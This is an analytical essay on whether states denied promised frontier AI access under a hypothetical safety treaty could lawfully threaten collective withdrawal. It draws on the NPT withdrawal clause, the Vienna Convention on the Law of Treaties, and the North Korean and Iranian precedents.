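# Collective threats to leave an AI agreement when promised access is withheld

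## What is the bargain, and why might excluded states threaten to leave it?

A collective withdrawal threat is a warning by several parties to a treaty that they will leave together unless another party does something, usually something it has already promised. States have threatened to leave treaties, alone and in groups, in disputes over nuclear weapons and international criminal justice. No AI treaty with the necessary bargain appears to be in force, so an account of such threats over AI has to rely on draft texts, precedents and reasoning about what states would want.

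Suppose forty states sign an agreement on advanced AI. Each promises not to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power, and to let inspectors into its large data centres. In return, the two states whose companies build the most capable models promise that by the end of year three the forty will be able to use those models and buy the chips that run them. The forty comply from the first day, but year three ends without the promised access. The two states say security testing needs more time and give no new date. Some months later, the forty send a joint letter saying they will all give notice that they are leaving unless they get access by the next summer.

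The two states in this story and the companies under their jurisdiction are the *incumbents*. They hold frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and have promised others access to it. The forty are the *excluded states*, which have accepted limits on AI but still lack what the incumbents promised them. That *promised access* can consist of models, computing power, chips or know-how, due by a stated date or once some condition holds. The *safety regime* is the agreement's limits on dangerous AI and the inspection and enforcement behind them. *Withdrawal*, or exit, is a state's formal departure from the treaty, which ends its future obligations under it. The forty's letter is a withdrawal threat. Their complaint is about access, but they threaten to damage the safety regime, which presumably protects them too.

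### The nuclear model

Most of this design comes from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other party gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, these parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and are promised help developing it, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The restraint begins at once and inspectors can check it, but the disarmament promise has no deadline. The NPT also restricts trade, which matters a good deal for the AI versions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes Article III as restricting parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with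 IAEA safeguards.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judges that nuclear models dominate among proposals concerned with catastrophic risk and international security. Some of the lessons are warnings, including one from the Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered after the Second World War to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and rivals should be expected to react the same way to AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.

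Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. A state can forgo nuclear weapons and still build hospitals and factories much as before, but if it forgoes frontier AI, it may be giving up something they will come to need. The promise of access therefore matters more to the bargain than the NPT's promise of peaceful technology did.

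### What AI proposals offer states outside the frontier

The inducement is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Governments and companies could share inputs (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or money. Some people favour this for the sake of development or national self-determination. The motive relevant here is to give other states a reason to sign up to safety rules, which leading states could do by tying the benefits to compliance. Dennis and colleagues also warn that leading states may be reluctant to part with valuable resources, and that powerful states may use the benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

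An earlier proposal relied more on penalties. In 2023 Robert Trager and others suggested that an international body certify states whose AI oversight met its standards, and that states without a certificate face limits on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews this and similar plans, gives the proposal's threshold as 10^24 arithmetic operations of training. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had already taken about twenty times that many.

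Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would turn the American-led export controls on advanced chips into a conditional offer. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor them. Only states that the agency found compliant could import state-of-the-art AI chips in quantity, but a state that failed could fix the problems and apply again. Belfield stresses that these chips are hard to stockpile because each generation falls behind within years or even months, so withholding new ones keeps a state from competing at the frontier. This helps enforcement, but it also weakens the position of a state waiting for promised access, because suppliers can stop the flow at any time and the chips the state already owns lose value in the meantime. Belfield concedes that critics may repeat an old objection to the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability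 and those that may not.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a draft treaty presented as work in progress, describes a single American-led project with a monopoly on building AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. A country outside the project is "in good standing" if it verifiably trains no model using more than 10^27 operations without permission and does not attack a member. It can then buy access to the project's models over the internet, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

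This offer is fairly generous on paper, but it covers only the models that the project has chosen to open up, and the draft sets no date for any of them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Their combined 67% is just over the two-thirds that the draft requires for deciding when to deploy a model and which countries are in good standing, so the founders could settle both questions without anyone else's vote. These interim terms would last until five years after AGI, or until 2045 at the latest. An excluded state could therefore wait a very long time without being able to show that the draft's terms had been broken. Forethought acknowledges that the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance, and offers this as a reason for Washington to join.

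### Why delay might suit the incumbents

In the invented case, the forty states keep their side of the deal first. By year three, the incumbents already have most of what they wanted: fewer competitors at the frontier and inspectors in other countries' data centres. Granting the forty access at that point means giving something up for little in return, unless the incumbents expect the forty to take those benefits away if access is withheld.

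Wider access can spread dangerous capabilities, as Dennis and colleagues warn, and it can help a rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and suggests that what states want from an agreement may depend sensitively on that gap. With so short a lead, an incumbent has reason to worry about what might leak to the other incumbent through forty new customers. Withholding access also preserves leverage, since a state still hoping for access has a reason to comply. And if Belfield is right about how fast chips go out of date, a state that has gone three years without new ones is further from the frontier in year four than when it signed, so its alternative to the agreement gets worse while it waits.

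This can happen without bad faith. A model may be too dangerous to release in year three, and outsiders cannot tell an honest safety delay from a convenient one. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blackout episode shows that frontier AI needs global governance* quotes the company's complaint that the order "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", and the forty would have even less information than the company did.

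Incumbents may still deliver access on time. Their companies want foreign customers, and competition for allies may be reason enough. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 was discussing who should get American models. But this competition may be fragile. A month later, China was reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its own best models, according to Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI*.

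An excluded state facing a delay could draw on the threats that Forethought's note lists as ways for other countries to bring the United States into a joint project. They could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, keep their citizens from working on American projects, build a rival programme, or in the extreme case attack data centres. Nearly all of these threats require an asset that most countries lack. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a place in the chip supply chain, and the European Union and India have large markets. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can at least block resolutions there. A country with none of these advantages can still threaten to end its own restraint, which the incumbents wanted enough to offer something in return. Withdrawing from the agreement is the formal way to do that.

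The hypothesis to test is that leaving is the main sanction available to states without frontier AI, a Security Council veto or a large market. There are reasons to doubt it. Forty countries with few advanced chips might not be able to train anything dangerous even if they were free to, in which case the incumbents could let them leave. A country that leaves also gives up its claim to the access it was demanding, and under a rule like Belfield's it would lose its chip imports as well.

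### How things stood in late 2026

Governments outside the United States had some experience of exclusion in 2026, without any treaty. In early June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was difficult, so the company took both offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Until then, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own computers, according to NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7*. Later that month, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confined the limited release of a new model to the United States. Dawn adds that the company agreed to let the government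 approve every customer for GPT-5.6. By September Washington had a "trusted partner" programme that gave chosen companies the most advanced models before their public release, though the headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that its rules were unclear.

The June shutdown did not last. Business Standard described the restriction as temporary in July. By November a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was the strongest model open to the public, scoring 65 points on one widely used index against 47 for the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The shutdown mainly damaged foreign users' confidence. An Indian lawyer told Business Standard that "model access is now a supply-chain risk".

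Cooperation with the United States on security evidently did not guarantee easier access to chips. On 15 November the US State Department announced that Singapore and eight other partners had signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements for advanced computing equipment to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers at higher risk of diverting the equipment elsewhere (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026).

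The offers that the United Nations and Barbados gathered at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November were all voluntary. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power, and that Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he had also proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, the UN's technology envoy said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. None of this obliges a holder of frontier AI to provide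 anything by a given date.

It is also unclear how badly most countries need what they are missing. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI argued just before the summit that countries can get much of the benefit by adapting openly available models to local needs. Many users seem to have reached a similar view. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the June order, so price probably explains more of the fall than fear of a cut-off does.

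Complaints about exclusion were still common. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" when the supply-chain declaration came out, according to VOA's paraphrase of its spokesperson. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, warned that inequality would grow if a few wealthy regions kept the capacity to develop and govern AI. At the G7 summit in June, allied governments raised access with the US Commerce Secretary, and NewsX describes talks about "trusted partners" that had produced no formal agreement. None of these accounts describes a government threatening to leave an AI forum, though a handful of news reports cannot establish that nobody has done so. There was also little to leave, since neither the G7 talks nor the Bridgetown framework had produced limits that a departing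 state could stop observing.

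## What does treaty law allow a dissatisfied state to do?

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules on whether the forty states in the invented case can leave, as they have threatened to do. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty either by following the treaty's own withdrawal provisions or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. The incumbents are unlikely to consent to losing the forty's restraint, so the forty would need a withdrawal clause. Article X.1 of the NPT is the natural one to examine. Joyner (2012) points out in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that many other arms control treaties contain essentially the same clause. The negotiators of an AI agreement might well copy it too.

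### The NPT's withdrawal clause

Article X.1 is a *supreme-interests clause*. It gives each party the right, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. The party must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance (the *notice period*) and state those events in the notice.

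The American and Soviet drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took most of the wording of its withdrawal clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests above ground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, compare the two texts and find two main additions: a withdrawing state must notify the Security Council and state its reasons. They rely heavily on a history of the negotiations by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, who thought these additions would slow a hasty withdrawal without limiting the basic right to withdraw.

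The words about sovereignty are a compromise. Soviet negotiators thought a state could always leave a treaty, and worried that a detailed clause might suggest otherwise. The Americans insisted on a clause because they believed the Senate would not approve the treaty without one. The final text affirms the sovereign right to withdraw and then attaches conditions to it.

"Extraordinary events" is vague on purpose. The 1963 British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a breach by another party or a dangerous test by a country outside the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was about China, which was about to start testing. The general phrase covered China without naming it. When the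 same phrase went into the NPT, neither superpower wanted to define its limits in advance. The US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds. Nielsen and Simpson explain that the wording allowed West Germany and Italy to assume they could leave if NATO broke up.

"Supreme interests" sets a high bar for withdrawal, and some governments tried to lower it. Brazil wanted to allow withdrawal over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's supreme interest. Nigeria suggested adding "important international developments" likely to jeopardise national interests. The treaty adopted neither proposal. A state that merely expects to need frontier AI in ten years would therefore have a weak case for withdrawing, because the danger to its interests must already exist.

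The three-month notice period for leaving the NPT came from the test ban treaty, and Shaker records no notable objection to it. Brazil objected to notifying the Security Council, which would include states that had not joined the NPT. The American representative replied that it was important for the Council to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet representative said that an explanation directly from the departing state would help the Council do its job. Romania argued that the government sending a notice should decide what it said, but its proposal to delete the statement of reasons also failed.

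### Who judges the reasons?

A withdrawing state judges its own reasons first. The dispute is over whether anyone can then overrule it.

Joyner argues that nobody else can cancel a state's decision to withdraw from the treaty, though other governments and the Security Council can criticise it. The state may withdraw if "it decides" that the conditions hold, and it reports the events that "it regards" as dangerous. The only limit he accepts is the general duty to act in good faith, which means the state's reasons must be sincere and not a pretext. Following the legal scholar Masahiko Asada, Joyner also holds that a state may be liable for a defective withdrawal notice, but that the defect does not keep it in the treaty.

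His best evidence is from practice. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had a very similar withdrawal clause, because the treaty prevented it from building the missile defences it wanted. Washington cited no specific extraordinary event, and no state, including Russia, challenged the validity of its reasons. In a 2007 working paper, the US government also conceded that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the grounds that the reasons for it are "frivolous or improper".

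Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue instead that the Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons for leaving are good enough. They see little point in requiring the state to send its reasons to the Council otherwise. They therefore reject North Korea's stated reasons for leaving, which were an American military exercise with South Korea and the supposed bias of inspectors. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, add that the Council could stop a withdrawal, impose sanctions or make the departing state give up nuclear equipment.

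The negotiating record supports a right to discuss a state's reasons for withdrawing better than a right to reject them. The American reply to Brazil was about discussion, and the Soviet reply was mostly about information. Bunn and Timerbaev also quote Egypt as agreeing that withdrawal should not be at a state's absolute discretion, and treat this as support for the American-Soviet text. But their footnote dates the Egyptian statement to March 1966, well over a year before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted their identical drafts. Egypt asked for a clause that made withdrawal depend on specific wrongs, and the final text lists none.

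The Security Council does have the powers that Bunn and Rhinelander describe, but they come from the UN Charter and depend on a threat to the peace. Whether the Council acts need not depend on how good a state's reasons for leaving are. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may review and judge those reasons but may not veto the withdrawal. This is probably the best reading of Article X.1 taken alone. It is also close to the older view of Professor Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*. He thought the parties cannot have intended to let a state free itself whenever it liked, but accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself, in good faith.

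Suppose the AI agreement copied the NPT's withdrawal clause and the two incumbents were the United States and China. Each could veto any Security Council resolution supporting the forty. But to restrain the forty, they would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. They would also have to argue that forty countries with few advanced chips threaten international peace, which may be hard before any of them has trained a model.

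### Can a broken promise be an extraordinary event?

Several governments wanted the NPT to specify when a dissatisfied state could withdraw. Burma proposed making failure to carry out the disarmament article in good faith a ground for withdrawal, and Nigeria proposed a right to leave if the treaty's aims "are being frustrated". Neither phrase is in the treaty, so one could conclude that the drafters rejected the idea.

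But American officials named another party's violation as a prominent ground for leaving, and the superpowers avoided lists of every kind. Non-nuclear states also argued during the talks that blatant disregard of the disarmament aims might become an extraordinary event. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) cites Coppen's argument that negotiators saw the withdrawal clause as a way to press the nuclear powers to disarm. So the omission of Burma's wording probably does not rule out a broken promise as a ground for leaving. Joyner reaches a similar conclusion about access. Iran complained that Western governments had denied it the peaceful nuclear technology the NPT promised, and he thinks this and its other grievances would be at least as good a reason for leaving as the American one in 2002.

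The difficulty for an excluded state is showing that the events it cites are "extraordinary". Joyner quotes the jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui, who objected to North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bedjaoui argued that the American nuclear arsenal and the unfinished Korean war could not be extraordinary events, because both already existed when North Korea joined. By the same reasoning, an excluded state cannot rely simply on its lack of frontier AI, because it had none when it signed. It has to point to something that has happened since. A missed deadline would qualify, as would a sudden cut-off like the American order to Anthropic in June 2026.

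The dissatisfied state would also have to explain why its supreme interests are in danger. It would have a plausible case if its power stations and hospitals could not find the weaknesses in their own computers before attackers did, but a poor one if its companies just had to use a slightly worse model, at least if others take the phrase "supreme interests" seriously.

### Suspending the treaty because of a breach

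A state might prefer to remain a party but stop performing some of its duties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this, called *suspension*, in response to a *material breach*. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty outright or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

The incumbents would say that an AI safety agreement's purpose is safety and that access is a side benefit. A reviewer makes a similar argument about the NPT in a reply to Joyner's work published by the Arms Control Association, and suggests that a treaty's title may be the best evidence of its primary purpose, which in the NPT's case is non-proliferation. The excluded states have a good answer in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text from which governments negotiated the Vienna Convention. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts,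 chose the term "material" breach over "fundamental" breach because even an ancillary provision may have mattered a great deal in persuading a state to join, and a promise of access is meant to persuade states to join.

A breach is much harder to show when the promise is vague, as with the NPT's undated promise on disarmament. Pretorius and Sauer describe the resulting stalemate, in which the nuclear-weapon states say they are complying because the number of warheads has fallen greatly, while most other states disagree, pointing to the remaining arsenals and their modernisation.

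An individual state has fairly limited rights even after a clear breach. If the incumbents withhold access from one particular country, that country is *specially affected* and can suspend the treaty, wholly or partly, between itself and the incumbents. It could perhaps stop admitting the incumbents' inspectors or sharing data with them. But it could not start training a model above the limit, because it also owes compliance with that limit to the other thirty-nine states, which have not breached the treaty.

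The Commission noticed this problem in disarmament treaties, where a state that sees another arming itself cannot respond without breaking its promises to everyone else. It therefore added a rule that lets any party suspend the treaty towards all the others when a breach radically changes every party's position with respect to its remaining duties. The forty could invoke this rule, but late access, unlike secret rearmament, leaves them as safe as before and just as able to keep within the training limit. They would have to argue that restraint without access is a fundamentally different deal, which may be a fair complaint but is a strained reading of the rule.

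Article 60 also allows all the other parties, if unanimous, to suspend or terminate the treaty. If the two incumbents and the forty are the only parties and both incumbents are in breach, the forty might claim to be "the other parties" and agree among themselves to end the treaty. This argument is risky because the article refers to a breach by one party, and each incumbent could say that its consent is needed to act on the other's breach. Any one of the forty that was friendly to the incumbents could also block termination.

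Any of these steps would be slow if the incumbents objected. Under Articles 65 and 66, a state invoking a breach must notify the others and normally wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution. If they haven't found one after twelve months, either side can ask for a conciliation commission, which has another twelve months to issue a non-binding report. This could easily take more than two years, during which the chips the forty already own would go out of date.

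Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows about the breach but acts as if the treaty were continuing normally. The forty states should therefore protest in writing as soon as year three ends, even if they are willing to wait.

### Changed circumstances, and treaties with no exit clause

An excluded state might instead argue that circumstances have changed, since nobody expected its economy to depend so heavily on frontier AI. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a *fundamental change of circumstances* only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. The International Law Commission wanted the rule to be narrow because circumstances are always changing and any state could cite a change as grounds for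 leaving.

Withheld access would probably not meet these conditions. A treaty that promises access by a certain date is evidence that the negotiators foresaw a need for it, and a greater need for AI does not change the state's obligation to stay below the training limit. The state would have a better case if ordinary commercial models grew past the limit, so that a rule meant for a handful of laboratories restricted whole industries. Even then, the incumbents could argue that anyone who had followed AI for a few years would have expected that growth.

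The negotiators might also omit a withdrawal clause, perhaps because they want the limits to be permanent. Article 56 then prevents a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A state with such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. The parties' intention can be hard to establish. At a 1958 conference on the law of the sea, governments voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, against adding an exit clause to the conventions that codified existing law. The Commission records that some delegates thought a right to leave would be inconsistent with such treaties, while others thought the right existed without a clause.

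### Forty notices on the same day

The legal right to withdraw that Pretorius and Sauer rely on belongs to each state separately, though they describe withdrawal as something states can do collectively. Article X.1 gives the right to "each Party" and ties it to the supreme interests of "its country". Nothing in the Vienna Convention links one state's notice to another's. The forty states' joint letter is therefore a political document and doesn't start the notice period for any of them.

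To leave together, the forty states would have to send forty notices. The notices could share the same wording, but the reasons given would have to be true of each country, a requirement some could meet more easily than others. A flaw in one notice would not affect the rest. Under Article 68, each state could take back its notice at any time before it took effect, as North Korea did in 1993, a day before its notice was due to take effect. The incumbents would therefore have three months to persuade individual states to change their minds.

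The forty could not avoid this by agreeing among themselves to suspend the limits. Article 58 allows some of the parties to suspend a treaty between themselves, but not if doing so affects the other parties' rights. The incumbents have a right to the forty's restraint, so the forty could not use Article 58 to suspend the limits.

If all forty left, the treaty would survive. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Commission reasoned that this number concerns how a treaty starts, and that negotiators who want a permanent minimum can easily write one in. The AI agreement would still bind the two incumbents to each other, but they would owe the forty nothing further under it.

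Some treaties end if too few parties remain. Under Article XV of the 1948 Genocide Convention, the treaty lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women has a minimum of six, and the Commission lists others with minimums of five and three. If the AI agreement had 42 parties and a minimum of sixteen, the first 26 withdrawals would release only the states that withdrew, but the twenty-seventh would end the treaty for everyone. The incumbents would then lose the whole safety regime, but they would also be free of their own limits, so an incumbent that already regretted signing might not object.

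### What the forty could do

If the incumbents had a duty to provide access by the end of year three, the forty could use the withdrawal clause and cite the missed deadline as the extraordinary event. If Joyner is right, nobody could stop them from leaving. They could instead stay and suspend some of their dealings with the incumbents under Article 60. This would hurt the incumbents less than a mass withdrawal, but it would preserve the forty's claim to access.

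Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws normally has to leave the whole treaty, so the forty states could not drop the training limit and keep the promise of access. Under Article 70, withdrawal ends both sides' future duties but does not affect existing rights and obligations. The forty states could still claim reparation for the access they missed between the deadline and their departure, though the Convention does not give them a court in which to claim it. A state that had secretly trained a model above the limit would also remain responsible after leaving. Article 70 does not clearly settle whether a departing state may keep using chips or models it received as a member. Several governments have proposed making departing states give up nuclear equipment they received as members of a treaty.

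The incumbents might instead have promised access once security testing was complete, a condition they control. Article 26 requires them to keep that promise in good faith, so testing that never ended could eventually become a breach, though the forty would struggle to prove it.

If the agreement said only that the incumbents would "endeavour to widen access", the forty could do very little under Article 60. There would be no deadline to miss and probably no material breach, so the forty would have no good legal basis for suspending anything and no obvious claim to reparation if they left. They could still use the withdrawal clause, which does not require a breach. The incumbents would call the forty's reasons a pretext, and Bedjaoui's objection would be strong, but on Joyner's reading the notices would still take effect after three months. An incumbent that negotiates for vague wording to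 avoid being in breach may therefore leave its partners with withdrawal as their only lawful form of protest.

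## What did North Korea and Iran gain by leaving or threatening to leave?

North Korea is the only country that has left the NPT, and it announced its departure twice. After the first announcement, in 1993, it got direct talks with the United States and then a promise of two nuclear reactors, but it got no comparable offer after the second, in 2003. Iran has hinted at leaving for more than twenty years but has never given notice, even after two rounds of attacks on its nuclear sites.

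### North Korea's first notice

According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 only after the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance. It then spent more than five years putting off the agreement that would let in IAEA inspectors. When the inspectors started work, they found significant discrepancies in North Korea's figures, which raised the question of whether it had secretly separated plutonium, a material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two storage sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

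North Korea responded in March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA took the dispute to the Security Council a month later. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, four of the five permanent members and most of the other members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China objected, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea refused. In June, one day before the notice period ended, North Korea suspended its notice as direct talks with the United States began.

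These talks eventually produced the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea agreed to halt and later dismantle its production of weapons-grade material under IAEA inspection, comply fully with its safeguards agreement, remain in the NPT and resume dialogue with South Korea. The United States promised shipments of heavy fuel oil and two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material. It also agreed to normalise relations and formally assure North Korea that it would not threaten or attack it with nuclear weapons.

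On paper, the deal gave North Korea far more than the research assistance it had joined to get. The plutonium freeze held for nearly a decade. North Korea received the oil, but the reactors, which had a target date of 2003, fell years behind schedule and were never finished.

### Leaving on one day's notice

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. North Korean officials reportedly admitted to an American envoy, James Kelly, that they had a secret weapons programme, but later denied saying so. American officials said the programme used enriched uranium, a route to a bomb that the plutonium freeze did not block. The United States and its partners stopped supplying the fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to let them back in. Four days later North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day.

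The treaty requires three months' notice, but when North Korea announced its withdrawal a second time, it argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. Du Preez and Potter show that in its letter to the other parties, North Korea blamed President George W. Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes. Bunn and Rhinelander are therefore wrong to say that it apparently felt no need to give reasons this time. North Korea also said in the letter that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

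The short notice was valid if North Korea had only paused its earlier notice in June 1993, because one day was then left to run. If it had taken that notice back, it had to start again with a full three months. Du Preez and Potter describe the second reading as the general view, which means North Korea left on 10 April 2003. The governments that keep the treaty's official records made no statement. In 2004 Germany proposed a rule that a state violating the NPT could not use the right to withdraw, and under that rule North Korea might not have left at all. The parties have never formally settled whether or when it left.

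Excluded states in an AI agreement would benefit if a paused notice period resumed where it stopped, as North Korea claimed. A state could give notice once, pause it with one day left, and from then on be able to threaten the incumbents that it would leave the next day.

The Security Council did very little about North Korea's withdrawal. China and Russia opposed its involvement, and on 8 April 2003 China stalled a statement criticising North Korea for refusing inspection. The Council met in private the next day, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". The United States had helped get the subject onto the agenda in time, but asked for no action. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter think this threat probably made the Council more cautious. The Council was also badly divided over the war in Iraq.

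So for more than three years, North Korea faced little penalty at the United Nations for leaving the treaty. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon, and within a week the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The Council added to the sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017 the sanctions banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports. The bomb brought North Korea heavy penalties, but it is hard to find many that resulted from the withdrawal alone.

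### Was it the treaty or the plutonium?

When North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, it was also suspected of having a stock of plutonium, so its success does not show that giving notice achieves much by itself.

The timing suggests that the notice mattered. North Korea had not tested a weapon, and the dispute was about inspections of past activity. Yet within three months of giving notice it had direct talks with the United States, and it suspended the notice just before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States also made staying in the NPT one of North Korea's duties under the Agreed Framework. It had a particular reason to care about membership, because the NPT's first 25-year term was ending and its parties would decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Losing a member for the first time, two years before that vote, would have been embarrassing and perhaps dangerous.

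But the reactors and the oil came later, after a different crisis. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, from which it could have separated enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the separation plant when former president Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that North Korea was ready to negotiate. Carter went in June 1994, a year after North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice. Bunn and Rhinelander place his visit before the suspension, which makes the episode look like one successful withdrawal threat. By the time of the visit the urgent problem was the fuel, and the United States would presumably have wanted to stop a hostile country from turning it into bombs whether or not that country belonged to the NPT.

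The second notice also fits this reading. North Korea carried out its threat in 2003, and the six-country talks that China then hosted had made little progress two years later. One could reply that a threat loses its bargaining value once a state has carried it out. But India and Pakistan provide some further evidence that nuclear weapons can be enough to make other governments deal with a state. They never joined the NPT, so they could not threaten to leave it. According to du Preez and Potter, after the two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, most NPT members declined to endorse their nuclear status but continued to cooperate with them in many ways.

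Most likely, the withdrawal notice got North Korea a meeting, and its plutonium then determined how much the United States would offer. This is a guess from the order of events. A better test would be a state that had no weapons material but still won concessions by threatening to leave.

It was also unclear what North Korea wanted. Just before the second withdrawal took effect, du Preez and Potter wrote that North Korea might be escalating to get diplomatic recognition, a non-aggression pact and money. They saw its economic crisis and the slow progress of the Agreed Framework as important causes of this behaviour. But they also thought it might have decided that it needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, in which case it would have little reason to trade them away.

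The incumbents in an AI agreement would face the same uncertainty if the forty states gave notice. If the forty want access, providing it could persuade them to stay. If they have already decided to build their own frontier models, more access would help them do it sooner. Incumbents that suspect the states of planning to build their own models will be less willing to make concessions, even if the states only want access.

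### Iran's threats up to late 2026

Iran was already hinting at withdrawal before North Korea's first nuclear test. Bunn and Rhinelander wrote in 2005 that Iranian negotiators sometimes suggested, in talks with European governments about uranium enrichment, that Iran would leave if the Europeans pressed too hard.

These suggestions did not prevent the IAEA's board from reporting Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That July the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and it imposed sanctions in December and expanded them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, a summary by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. The summary attributes much of the economic damage to separate American sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions, but they returned in 2025, according to the Arms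 Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

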